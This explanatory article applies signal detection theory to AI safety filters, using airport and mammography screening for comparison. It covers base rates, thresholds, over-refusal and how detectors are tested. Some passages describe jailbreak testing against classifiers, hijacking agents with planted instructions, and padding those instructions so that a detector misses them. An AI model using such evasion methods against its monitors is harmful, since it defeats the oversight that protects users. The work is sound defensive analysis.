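# Rare harmful inputs, missed detections and over-refusal in AI safety filters

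## What it means to screen for rare targets

An AI safety filter is a program that reads the messages between users and a language model and flags or blocks whatever looks harmful, such as a request for help growing a dangerous virus. Almost everything it reads is harmless. Airport security officers face the same imbalance when they search X-ray images of luggage for knives and explosives, and so do radiologists when they check mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, for cancer in women without symptoms. Psychologists have studied both jobs closely, and much of what they learned is about how the rarity of targets affects the mistakes people make.

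Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of screened items that are real targets. It is fairly well known for mammography. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, put it at about 0.3%, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. The figure depends a little on how cancers are counted. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report rates from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. These imply that radiologists working without AI found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and that nearly 2 more per 1,000 were found between screening rounds or within two years. So 0.3 to 0.5% is a fair range for the cancers that screening finds, and including the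 later ones raises the Swedish total to about 0.7%.

Nobody has a comparable figure for harmful requests to AI systems. A biopsy settles whether a suspicious mammogram showed cancer, and many of the cancers a radiologist missed are discovered in the following years, but a harmful request that gets past a filter usually leaves no such trace. The closest published estimates are for users in distress, not misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI warned that these numbers may change materially, because a small difference in measurement has a large effect on the total when events are so rare. For example, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 would report a rate of 0.01% even if no message showed the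 signs it was looking for.

Flag rates do not show how common harmful requests are either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters flagged 0.05% of live traffic. That share includes false alarms and leaves out misses, so the true prevalence could be higher or lower.

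### Four outcomes

An item is either a target or harmless, and the judge either flags it or lets it pass. That makes four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Airport checkpoint | Mammography clinic | AI filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | An officer sends a bag with a knife in it to a hand search | A radiologist calls back a woman who has cancer | The filter blocks a request for help in making a weapon |
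| Miss | The bag with the knife goes through | The radiologist reports a visible cancer as normal | The request reaches the model and gets an answer |
| False alarm | An officer has a harmless bag searched | The radiologist calls back a healthy woman | The filter blocks a student's question about how vaccines work |
| Correct rejection | A harmless bag goes through | A healthy woman gets a normal result | The student gets an answer |

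The hit rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real targets that the judge flags, and the miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the judge flags. Prevalence isn't part of the calculation of these rates, because each is a share of only the targets or only the harmless items. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real targets, depends heavily on prevalence. Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate and "specificity" for one minus the false-alarm rate. Psychologists use "sensitivity" for d′, which is explained below, and the word has only that meaning here.

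A false alarm at a checkpoint leads to a second search and a delay of a few minutes. In a clinic, it leads to further tests and some fear. False alarms in an AI safety system are called over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing harmless requests, so users don't get help they should have had.

### Evidence, threshold and d′

One filter can have a higher hit rate than another because it is better at telling targets from harmless items, or merely because it is quicker to block. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that the judge, human or machine, reduces each item to a single number, the strength of the evidence that the item is a target. Targets get higher numbers on average, but the process is noisy. In baggage screening, for example, some harmless bags look alarming, and some knives lie edge-on and hardly show. A plot of the evidence therefore has two overlapping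 bell curves, one for harmless items and one further to the right for targets. The judge picks a threshold and flags everything above it. With any threshold in the overlap, the judge misses some targets and flags some harmless items.

To turn this into numbers, put the mean of the harmless items at 0 and the mean of the targets at d′, give both curves a standard deviation of 1, and place the threshold at t. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve below which a proportion p of the curve lies, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then z(false-alarm rate) = −t, and z(hit rate) = d′ − t. Subtraction removes the threshold altogether:

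d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the judge tells targets from harmless items, wherever the threshold happens to be. The threshold has a measure of its own, the criterion c, which is the distance of t from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means the judge is conservative and flags only when the evidence is above the midpoint. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to the question of when a language model should act.

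In the control group of the Swedish trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Their hit rate was 73.8% and their false-alarm rate was 1.5%. Since z(73.8%) = 0.64 and z(1.5%) = −2.17, d′ is 2.81 and c is 0.77. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms for single or double reading and helped point out suspicious areas. The hit rate there was 80.5% and the false-alarm rate was also 1.5%, so d′ is 3.03.

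The control group could also have reached 80.5% by calling back more women, and the formulas give the number of extra callbacks this would have taken. The table lists the two measured results and the points that each group would reach by moving its threshold.

| | d′ | c | Hit rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, stricter threshold | 2.81 | 1.17 | 59% | 41% | 0.5% |
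| Without AI, as measured | 2.81 | 0.77 | 73.8% | 26.2% | 1.5% |
| Without AI, looser threshold | 2.81 | 0.54 | 80.5% | 19.5% | 2.6% |
| With AI, as measured | 3.03 | 0.66 | 80.5% | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| With AI, slightly stricter threshold | 3.03 | 0.74 | 78% | 22% | 1.2% |

In the rows without AI, every gain in hits comes with more false alarms. Matching the AI-supported group's hits without AI would mean calling back 26 healthy women in every 1,000 instead of 15. The last row has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the measured result without AI, which is possible only with a higher d′.

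A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. Changing the threshold moves the judge along one curve, while a better detector has a curve closer to the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low. The curve can be summarized by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen target yields more evidence than a randomly chosen harmless item. This area is 50% for guessing and, if the model's assumptions hold, about 98% for the radiologists without AI.

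One of those assumptions, that both bell curves are equally wide, fails for X-ray images of bags. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional screeners judge 128 images, half of them with a prohibited item, once in their normal way and once with an instruction to flag more freely. If d′ were independent of the threshold it would have stayed put. It fell. A variant that allows unequal widths did stay constant:

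d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the harmless items divided by the spread of the targets, and the screeners' results fitted an s of 0.6. A second experiment with 124 officers gave 0.5. The targets' spread is probably larger because some prohibited items are much harder to detect than others. If mammograms followed the same pattern as bags, the looser threshold in the table would give a false-alarm rate of about 3.6% instead of 2.6%. A small difference in d′ between two judges with very different thresholds is therefore weak evidence that one is the better detector. The same caution probably applies to AI filters, since harmful requests also range from blunt to carefully disguised.

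### Safety classifiers and the model's own refusals

A safety filter, technically called a safety classifier, is an automated system separate from the language model it guards. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and often use the two protections together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors around it, and adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about such arrangements.

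An input classifier judges the request before the model sees it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that labels the user's prompt safe or unsafe and gives the relevant policy category. An output classifier reads the model's answer, and an exchange classifier reads both. The exchange classifier built by Cunningham and colleagues checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in light of the prompt, a batch of words at a time, as the model produces it. Anthropic's previous system used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and testers got past it with conversations in which neither the input nor the output looked harmful alone.

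Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs after setting both thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Paid testers trying to break the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. This resembles the Swedish result, with fewer misses at an equal rate of refusals, though the counts are small and the classifiers guarded different models.

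Developers differ in what they do when a classifier fires. On Anthropic's developer platform, the customer receives a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it, such as cyber or biological harm. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the classifier can fire before the model has written anything or partway through an answer, in which case the customer should discard the partial answer. The customer can also set up a fallback, which sends the flagged request to another model, usually a less capable one.

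Unlike a classifier's refusal, a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text with no marker, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A company can therefore count its classifier's refusals by category, but a person or a program has to read the model's answers to find out how often it declined. This reading is error-prone. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used a language model to sort answers into six categories, including refusal. A human rater checked 105 of the labels and agreed with 69% of them.

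False alarms also have different causes. A classifier may react to material that the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, also cover files, search results and stored memory. Engineers can also set the classifier's threshold directly, and some companies let customers set it. The "block few" option in Google's *Safety settings* blocks only content with a high probability of being harmful, though protections against core harms such as danger to children stay on regardless. The strictest option in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* blocks even content with a low score.

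Developers can't set the model's own threshold directly, but they can shift it by changing the wording of the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with a range of system prompts, counting each refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and each refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. As the prompts went from vague to explicit, with a default action for doubtful cases, the models became more willing to refuse but hardly better at choosing what to refuse. Average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while average d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. For a model with those average values, the hit rate would rise from 75% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 4.6% to 5.8%.

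The differences between models were much larger. d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on a full set of 850 requests. They tested three leading commercial models on 30 requests or fewer, which is too few to rank them.

### Targets that adapt

Smugglers and people who want to misuse a language model adapt to screening, whereas tumours do not. In signal detection theory, a smuggler who learns to hide a knife behind a laptop moves the curve for targets closer to the curve for harmless items. This lowers d′, even though the officers are as skilled as before and the threshold has not moved. A clinic can rely on a measured hit rate until its equipment, staff or patients change, but a filter's hit rate holds only for the kinds of attack in the test. Cunningham and colleagues observe that adversaries typically develop new kinds of attack to get round defences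 that used to work.

Attackers on an AI system also learn faster than smugglers. A smuggler who fails may go to prison, while a user blocked by a filter finds out within seconds and can try another wording. Anthropic charges customers for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It applies the charge only in categories where it measures few false alarms.

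One miss can also lead to many more. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak, a method of disguise that works on most questions in a field, can reuse it as often as they like. In radiology, by contrast, overlooking one tumour doesn't make the next one harder to see. An average miss rate doesn't show this difference, so Cunningham and colleagues also recorded how long testers took to find universal jailbreaks. The testers found four that got the older system to answer all eight test questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours of work. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

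## How rarity changes the share of false alarms and the best threshold

Suppose that harmful requests become ten times rarer while a filter and its threshold stay exactly as they are. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate don't change, but its precision falls, because the pile of flagged requests now holds a tenth as many harmful ones and about as many harmless ones as before. It is easy to take that fall as a sign that the filter has got worse. (Human screeners are a different matter, since they tend to move their thresholds when targets are rare.)

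A short formula gives the size of the fall. Let π be the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Of N requests, πN are harmful, and the filter flags a share H of them. It also flags a share F of the (1 − π)N harmless ones. N cancels out, which leaves

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

A hypothetical service gets 10 million requests a day, and its filter has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, there are 100 harmful requests a day. The filter catches 95 of them but also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is below 2%. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the same filter has a precision of 95%.

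| Prevalence | Harmful requests a day | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 4,750,000 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by H/F, which is 1,900 for this filter. Half of its flags are correct when about 1 request in 1,900 is harmful. Below that point, precision falls almost in proportion to prevalence.

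Computer security researchers faced this problem long before developers of language models did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The hit rate matters much less. If it drops from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real falls from 67% to 58%. The same arithmetic applies to any rare target.

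Overall accuracy is even less informative than precision. In the last row of the table, the filter makes 5,005 mistakes in 10 million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%. A program that never flagged anything would make 100 mistakes and have an accuracy of 99.999%.

How much low precision matters depends on what a flag leads to. If a false alarm only blocks one request, the effect on users depends on the false-alarm rate, which is 1 in 2,000 harmless requests in every row of the table. If a person has to read each flagged request, the last row means reading about 53 harmless messages for every harmful one. At two minutes each, that takes 170 hours a day. Axelsson expected that a security officer in this position would soon learn to ignore every alarm. A second, more careful automatic check can reduce the number of requests people have to read, which is one reason to screen in stages.

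### Why balanced test sets mislead

Developers usually test filters on sets in which a large share of the items is harmful, because at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a random sample would need 10 million requests to contain 100 harmful ones, and someone would have to find them. A balanced set, in which half the items are harmful, is an easy way to measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. But the precision measured on it, and any score that includes precision, applies to traffic in which half of all requests are harmful.

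*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a mail program or a browser, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads. Detectors look for signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's actions. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

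They then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. One was a simple statistical model that uses the agent's choice of tools and features such as session length. The area under its ROC curve was 0.879. It caught 77% of the attacks in the test and flagged 19% of the harmless sessions. In a balanced test, about 80% of its flags would be real attacks, a precision of 0.80. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision drops to 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every attack caught. If 0.1% are attacks, it drops to 0.004. A second detector, which uses the order of the agent's actions, caught only 68% of the attacks but flagged only 4.5% of the harmless sessions, so its precision was higher, at 0.238, when 2% of sessions are attacks.

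Precision also depended on the kind of harmless session in the test. The simple detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. With attacks fixed at 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 0.076 with the test's mix, and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A precision figure therefore means little unless the tester also describes the harmless items. This probably applies to chatbot filters too, which would raise more false alarms on a service used by virologists than on one used for recipes.

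AlignmentCheck, a ready-made monitor, had the same problem. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31% in AgentDrift. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.320 in the first and 0.054 in AgentDrift.

Abbasi and colleagues chose the 2% themselves, because nobody knows how often attackers hijack real agents. Their detectors also raise false alarms far more often than the best chatbot filters, such as the Anthropic classifiers that flagged 0.05% of live traffic. The study is therefore better evidence about how people test detectors than about the precision of filters now in use.

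Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, did a similar calculation for language models used to detect hidden agendas in other models' answers, such as covert advertising or emotional manipulation. Half of their test answers had such an agenda. When GPT-4.1 was used to detect only one kind, needless refusal and moralising, its precision was 82% and its hit rate was 99%. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%. At that rate, precision would be about 19% if 5% of answers had the agenda.

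In a harder version of the test, the judge did not know which kind of agenda to look for. The table lists the average hit and false-alarm rates for four judges, and their F1 scores, which combine precision and hit rate. The last four columns follow from the formulas for d′, c and precision.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | d′ | c | Precision at 50% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
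| o3 | 48% | 3% | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 94% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.33 | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 0.77 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 81% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 0.75 | 1.6 | −1.23 | 60% | 1.5% |

Of the four judges, o3 has by far the lowest F1, but at a prevalence of 1%, a flag from o3 is nine times as likely to be correct as one from Claude Opus 4. The judges have similar d′ and differ mainly in their thresholds, so a developer who chose the one with the best F1 would mostly be choosing a threshold suited to data in which hidden agendas are common. Newer models have surpassed all four and may well be better judges, but choosing among them by F1 would have the same problem.

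A filter that does nothing useful can also get a high F1 score. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) consists of 1,000 paired records of an agent's early steps, and only one record in each pair leads up to an unethical act. The smallest model tested scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is exactly the score for flagging everything in a balanced test. At a prevalence of 1%, flagging everything would score 0.02. Three dedicated safety classifiers scored far lower than the smallest model, between 0.18 and 0.26. But a filter that caught one bad record in eight and never raised a false alarm would score 0.22, and when targets are rare it would be much more useful than one that flags everything. F1 alone doesn't show whether the three classifiers were like that.

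A better practice is to report the hit rate at a false-alarm rate low enough for real use. This can change which method looks better. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a model reason before classifying a text improved overall accuracy. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, reasoning cut the hit rate of one safety classifier from 40.0% to 13.8%.

Measuring very low false-alarm rates takes a lot of harmless items. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 harmless items with no false alarms. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, one detector that read the full text of each session flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, its precision could then be as low as 15%. The detector had also largely learned the templates behind the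 synthetic sessions, and it did no better than chance on a second benchmark.

### The threshold that costs least

A filter can keep its precision up by demanding more evidence, but then it misses more. How much evidence to demand depends on what the two errors cost. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that, given the evidence, a request has a probability p of being harmful. Letting it through costs p × C_M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_F. Blocking is cheaper when

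p/(1 − p) > C_F/C_M

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the odds before any evidence, π/(1 − π), times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this evidence is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. So the filter should block when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (C_F/C_M)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954, and say that diagnosticians hardly use it. Their version adds the benefit of each correct decision to the cost of the matching error, so the cost of a false alarm includes the value of the help the user would have received.

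Call the right-hand side β. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at criterion c is e^(d′c), so the best criterion is

c = ln(β)/d′

The next table applies this to a filter with a d′ of 4 on the same service, which receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful.

| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Best c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses a day | False alarms a day |
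|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.73 | 39% | 0.01% | 39 | 970 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 20% | 0.08% | 20 | 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 8 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2 | 227,000 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 0.5 | 772,000 |

For someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for this filter still lets through a fifth of the harmful requests, because such requests are so rare. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the best threshold for the same filter and the same relative harms would miss only 0.5% of the harmful requests and block nearly 8% of the harmless ones. A high miss rate therefore doesn't prove that a filter is bad or that its developer was careless.

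A d′ of 4 is also generous. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) gives typical values between 1 and 2 for common diagnostic tests, including 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for a blood test for prostate cancer, and describes values of 3 or more as rare. With a d′ of 2, a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 and a miss counted as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold misses 90% of the harmful requests. Such a filter is hardly worth having unless a miss is far more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

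The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how many false alarms a given threshold implicitly treats as being as bad as one miss. The filter in the first example caught 95% of harmful requests and flagged 0.05% of harmless ones. Its threshold treats a miss as being as bad as about 1,700 false alarms if 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, but only 1.7 if 1 in 100 is.

Mammography gives much lower ratios. Swets and colleagues use the example of a radiologist who orders further tests when the probability of cancer reaches 5%, and so treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises the ratio to 49. If about 0.7% of the women in the Swedish trial had cancer, the hit and false-alarm rates of the radiologists who worked without AI imply a similar ratio of about 16, or 27 if the curves are as unequal in width as those for X-ray images of bags.

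Scurich and colleagues call the choice of trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment" and point out that aviation security officials make it implicitly. Similarly, Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, writes that health care decision makers are often unaware of the ratio behind their threshold, or are unable or reluctant to reveal it.

When the relative harm of misses and false alarms is unknown, Swets and colleagues allow a simpler rule: fix a tolerable false-alarm rate and catch as many targets as possible within it. Anthropic roughly followed this rule when it compared two classifiers, each set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of conversations. The rule is practical, but it leaves the value judgment implicit. For a filter with a d′ of 4, a 0.1% limit implies that a miss is as bad as about 130 false alarms if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and as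 bad as about 13,000 if 1 in a million is. Since nobody knows the prevalence of harmful requests, a developer who adopts such a limit can't tell which of these judgments it has made. If the classifier was trained on balanced data, the developer also has to correct its probabilities for the real base rate.

### When the cost of a miss is disputed

For the worst kinds of misuse, the cost of a miss is mostly guesswork. Suppose a false alarm causes a dollar's worth of annoyance and a biological attack would do a trillion dollars of damage. If one missed request in a million leads to an attack, the average miss costs a million dollars. If one in a billion does, it costs a thousand dollars. Both rates are invented, but it's hard to see what evidence would rule out either. The best threshold blocks 7.7% of harmless requests in the first case and 0.08% in the second.

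In the example with a d′ of 4, if a developer believes that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms when it is really as bad as 100,000, the total harm from errors is more than four times what it would be at the best threshold. If the developer believes the figure is 100,000 when it is really 1,000, the total harm is about eight times what it would be at the best threshold.

When people disagree about where to set the threshold, the point halfway between their choices is usually not the best compromise. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) shows that when the harm from an error varies, the threshold that is best on average is not the average of the best thresholds. Suppose a miss is equally likely to be as bad as 1,000 or 100,000 false alarms. On average it is as bad as 50,500, and the best threshold for that average misses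 3.4% of harmful requests, while the halfway threshold misses 7.7%. The best threshold is much closer to the one for the high estimate, so a small chance of enormous harm can determine the choice, though people also disagree about whether it should.

The formula also assumes that every miss does the same amount of harm and that the harm from separate errors adds up. Neither is quite true. The second person to obtain the same dangerous instructions may add less risk than the first, and a researcher whose work a filter blocks twenty times in a day has probably lost more than twenty people blocked once each have lost combined.

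### When attackers try again

The formula treats each request as a separate event, but a blocked attacker can rephrase and resend. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts and a 92% chance within 50. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are too low for an attacker who learns from each refusal and too high for one who keeps repeating a weak disguise.

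Retrying can make the filter's statistics look better even as more attackers succeed. If the 100 daily harmful requests in the first example come from 100 different people, and each person keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, they will need 20 attempts each on average at a miss rate of 5%. The filter then receives 2,000 harmful requests a day and flags 1,900 of them. Prevalence rises to about 1 in 5,000, and precision rises from 1.9% to 28%. The hit rate is still 95%, but all 100 attackers succeed, compared with only 5 before.

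For determined attackers, then, the useful figure is the share who eventually succeed, or how long they take to succeed. A lower miss rate still helps, because attackers need more attempts and the developer gets more flags from the same account to act on. Attackers would need an average of 5 attempts to succeed at a miss rate of 20% and 44 at 2.3%, the rates for the two main thresholds in the table of costs.

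Attackers can also change the evidence a detector relies on. Abbasi and colleagues noticed that their detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, which an attacker partly controls. When they added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the simple detector's hit rate fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still have hijacked an agent. Only one of the eleven evaluations in their audit had tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

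One response is to make the screening less predictable. The US Transportation Security Administration chooses passengers for quicker screening partly at random, so that nobody can count on getting it. Scurich and colleagues calculated how many extra errors such a policy causes, assuming that low-risk and other passengers are equally common and that both errors are equally bad. With a d′ of 3, the average of the two error rates was 7% with a fixed threshold, 13% with moderate randomness and 22% with somewhat more. With a d′ of 1, the same amounts of randomness raised errors by less than a third. They did not estimate how many attackers the randomness would deter. The extra errors may be worth accepting at an airport, but randomness would probably backfire in an AI filter, because an attacker could resend the same request until it passed.

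## Why human screeners miss more when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, even if they are just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is a rise in the miss rate itself, whereas precision falls with rarity even if the miss rate stays the same.

Older research on vigilance had found a similar effect for signals that appear only briefly, such as a blip on a radar screen, which people miss if their attention drifts at the wrong moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different, because an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener chooses to move on.

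### From the laboratory to the clinic

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers search cluttered pictures that loosely resembled X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a follow-up with X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers looked only for guns and knives, because bombs are too hard for untrained people to spot. They missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 threats were in 1,000 bags.

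Volunteers know that nothing depends on their answers, so Evans and colleagues tested specialists at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a Boston hospital under invented names. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, and together they missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in a single session of about three hours, and on average they missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

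Besides prevalence, the session differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient's treatment depended on their readings. Evans and colleagues argue that these differences should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful. They also explain that a cleaner comparison is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of the women they screened had cancer. The 30% miss rate differs from the hospital's normal rate because the set included some cancers that an earlier reader had already overlooked.

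Airport officers show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz (2013) tested 125 newly trained officers on simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The officers found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that other researchers have found the effect when people look for skin lesions and road hazards.

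None of these experiments could test targets as rare as a bomb at a checkpoint, because they would have needed far too many images. Researchers at Duke University instead obtained records of 20 million searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search virtual bags for illegal items, as Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports. There were 78 kinds of illegal item, and 30 of them appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) showed that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, a relationship that accounts for 92% of the variation between items.

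The researchers did not choose how often each item appeared, and players had few chances to learn what the rarest ones looked like, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity. Real screeners have the same problem. An officer who finds a pocket knife every week may still be badly prepared to recognize a bomb. In breast cancer screening, one specific warning sign, a distortion in the structure of the tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, less than a tenth as often as cancer itself.

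### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

A searcher can miss a visible target by looking at it and judging it harmless, or by giving up before looking at it. Both seem more likely when targets are rare. People demand more evidence before calling something a target, and they lower their quitting threshold, the amount of searching they do before answering that nothing is there.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found evidence against a simpler explanation than these two changes, that people speed up whichever answer they give most often and so make careless mistakes. If that were right, people would rush to answer "present" when nearly every bag contains a threat. When Wolfe and Van Wert put threats in 98% of simulated bags, false alarms went up, as expected with a looser threshold, but the "present"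 answers were no faster than usual. The rare "absent" answers became much slower.

In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence smoothly over 1,000 searches. The threshold and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but sensitivity (d′) and the time people took to find a target did not. They concluded that prevalence affects two decisions, whether each object is a target and when to stop searching.

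That model assumes that people who stop searching without finding a target always answer "absent". Peltier and Becker (2017) doubt this in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, because false alarms at high prevalence are too common to fit that assumption. Some people apparently give up and guess "present" when targets are common enough that the guess is likely to be right.

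Eye tracking supports both parts of the explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of baggage search in which people looked at fewer objects as targets became rarer. When targets are rare, people are also more likely to reject one that they have looked straight at. In radiology, more than a third of missed cancers are in areas the radiologist never looked at, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

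Other experiments have tried to remove one cause to see whether the effect persists. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people road scenes so briefly that they could not give up early. People still missed more hazards when hazards were rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe two further experiments that point to the threshold for calling something a target. In one, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the object that most resembled the target, even if no target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and when there was a target, people often picked it. Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second question, whether the chosen object really was a target, and the effect came back. By then people had already picked an object, so the misses came from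 how they judged it.

It is harder to test whether a longer search would help, because people resist doing one. Researchers have used eye trackers to show people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Misses did not fall, but people did not search more thoroughly either, so the result is only weak evidence of what a thorough search would achieve.

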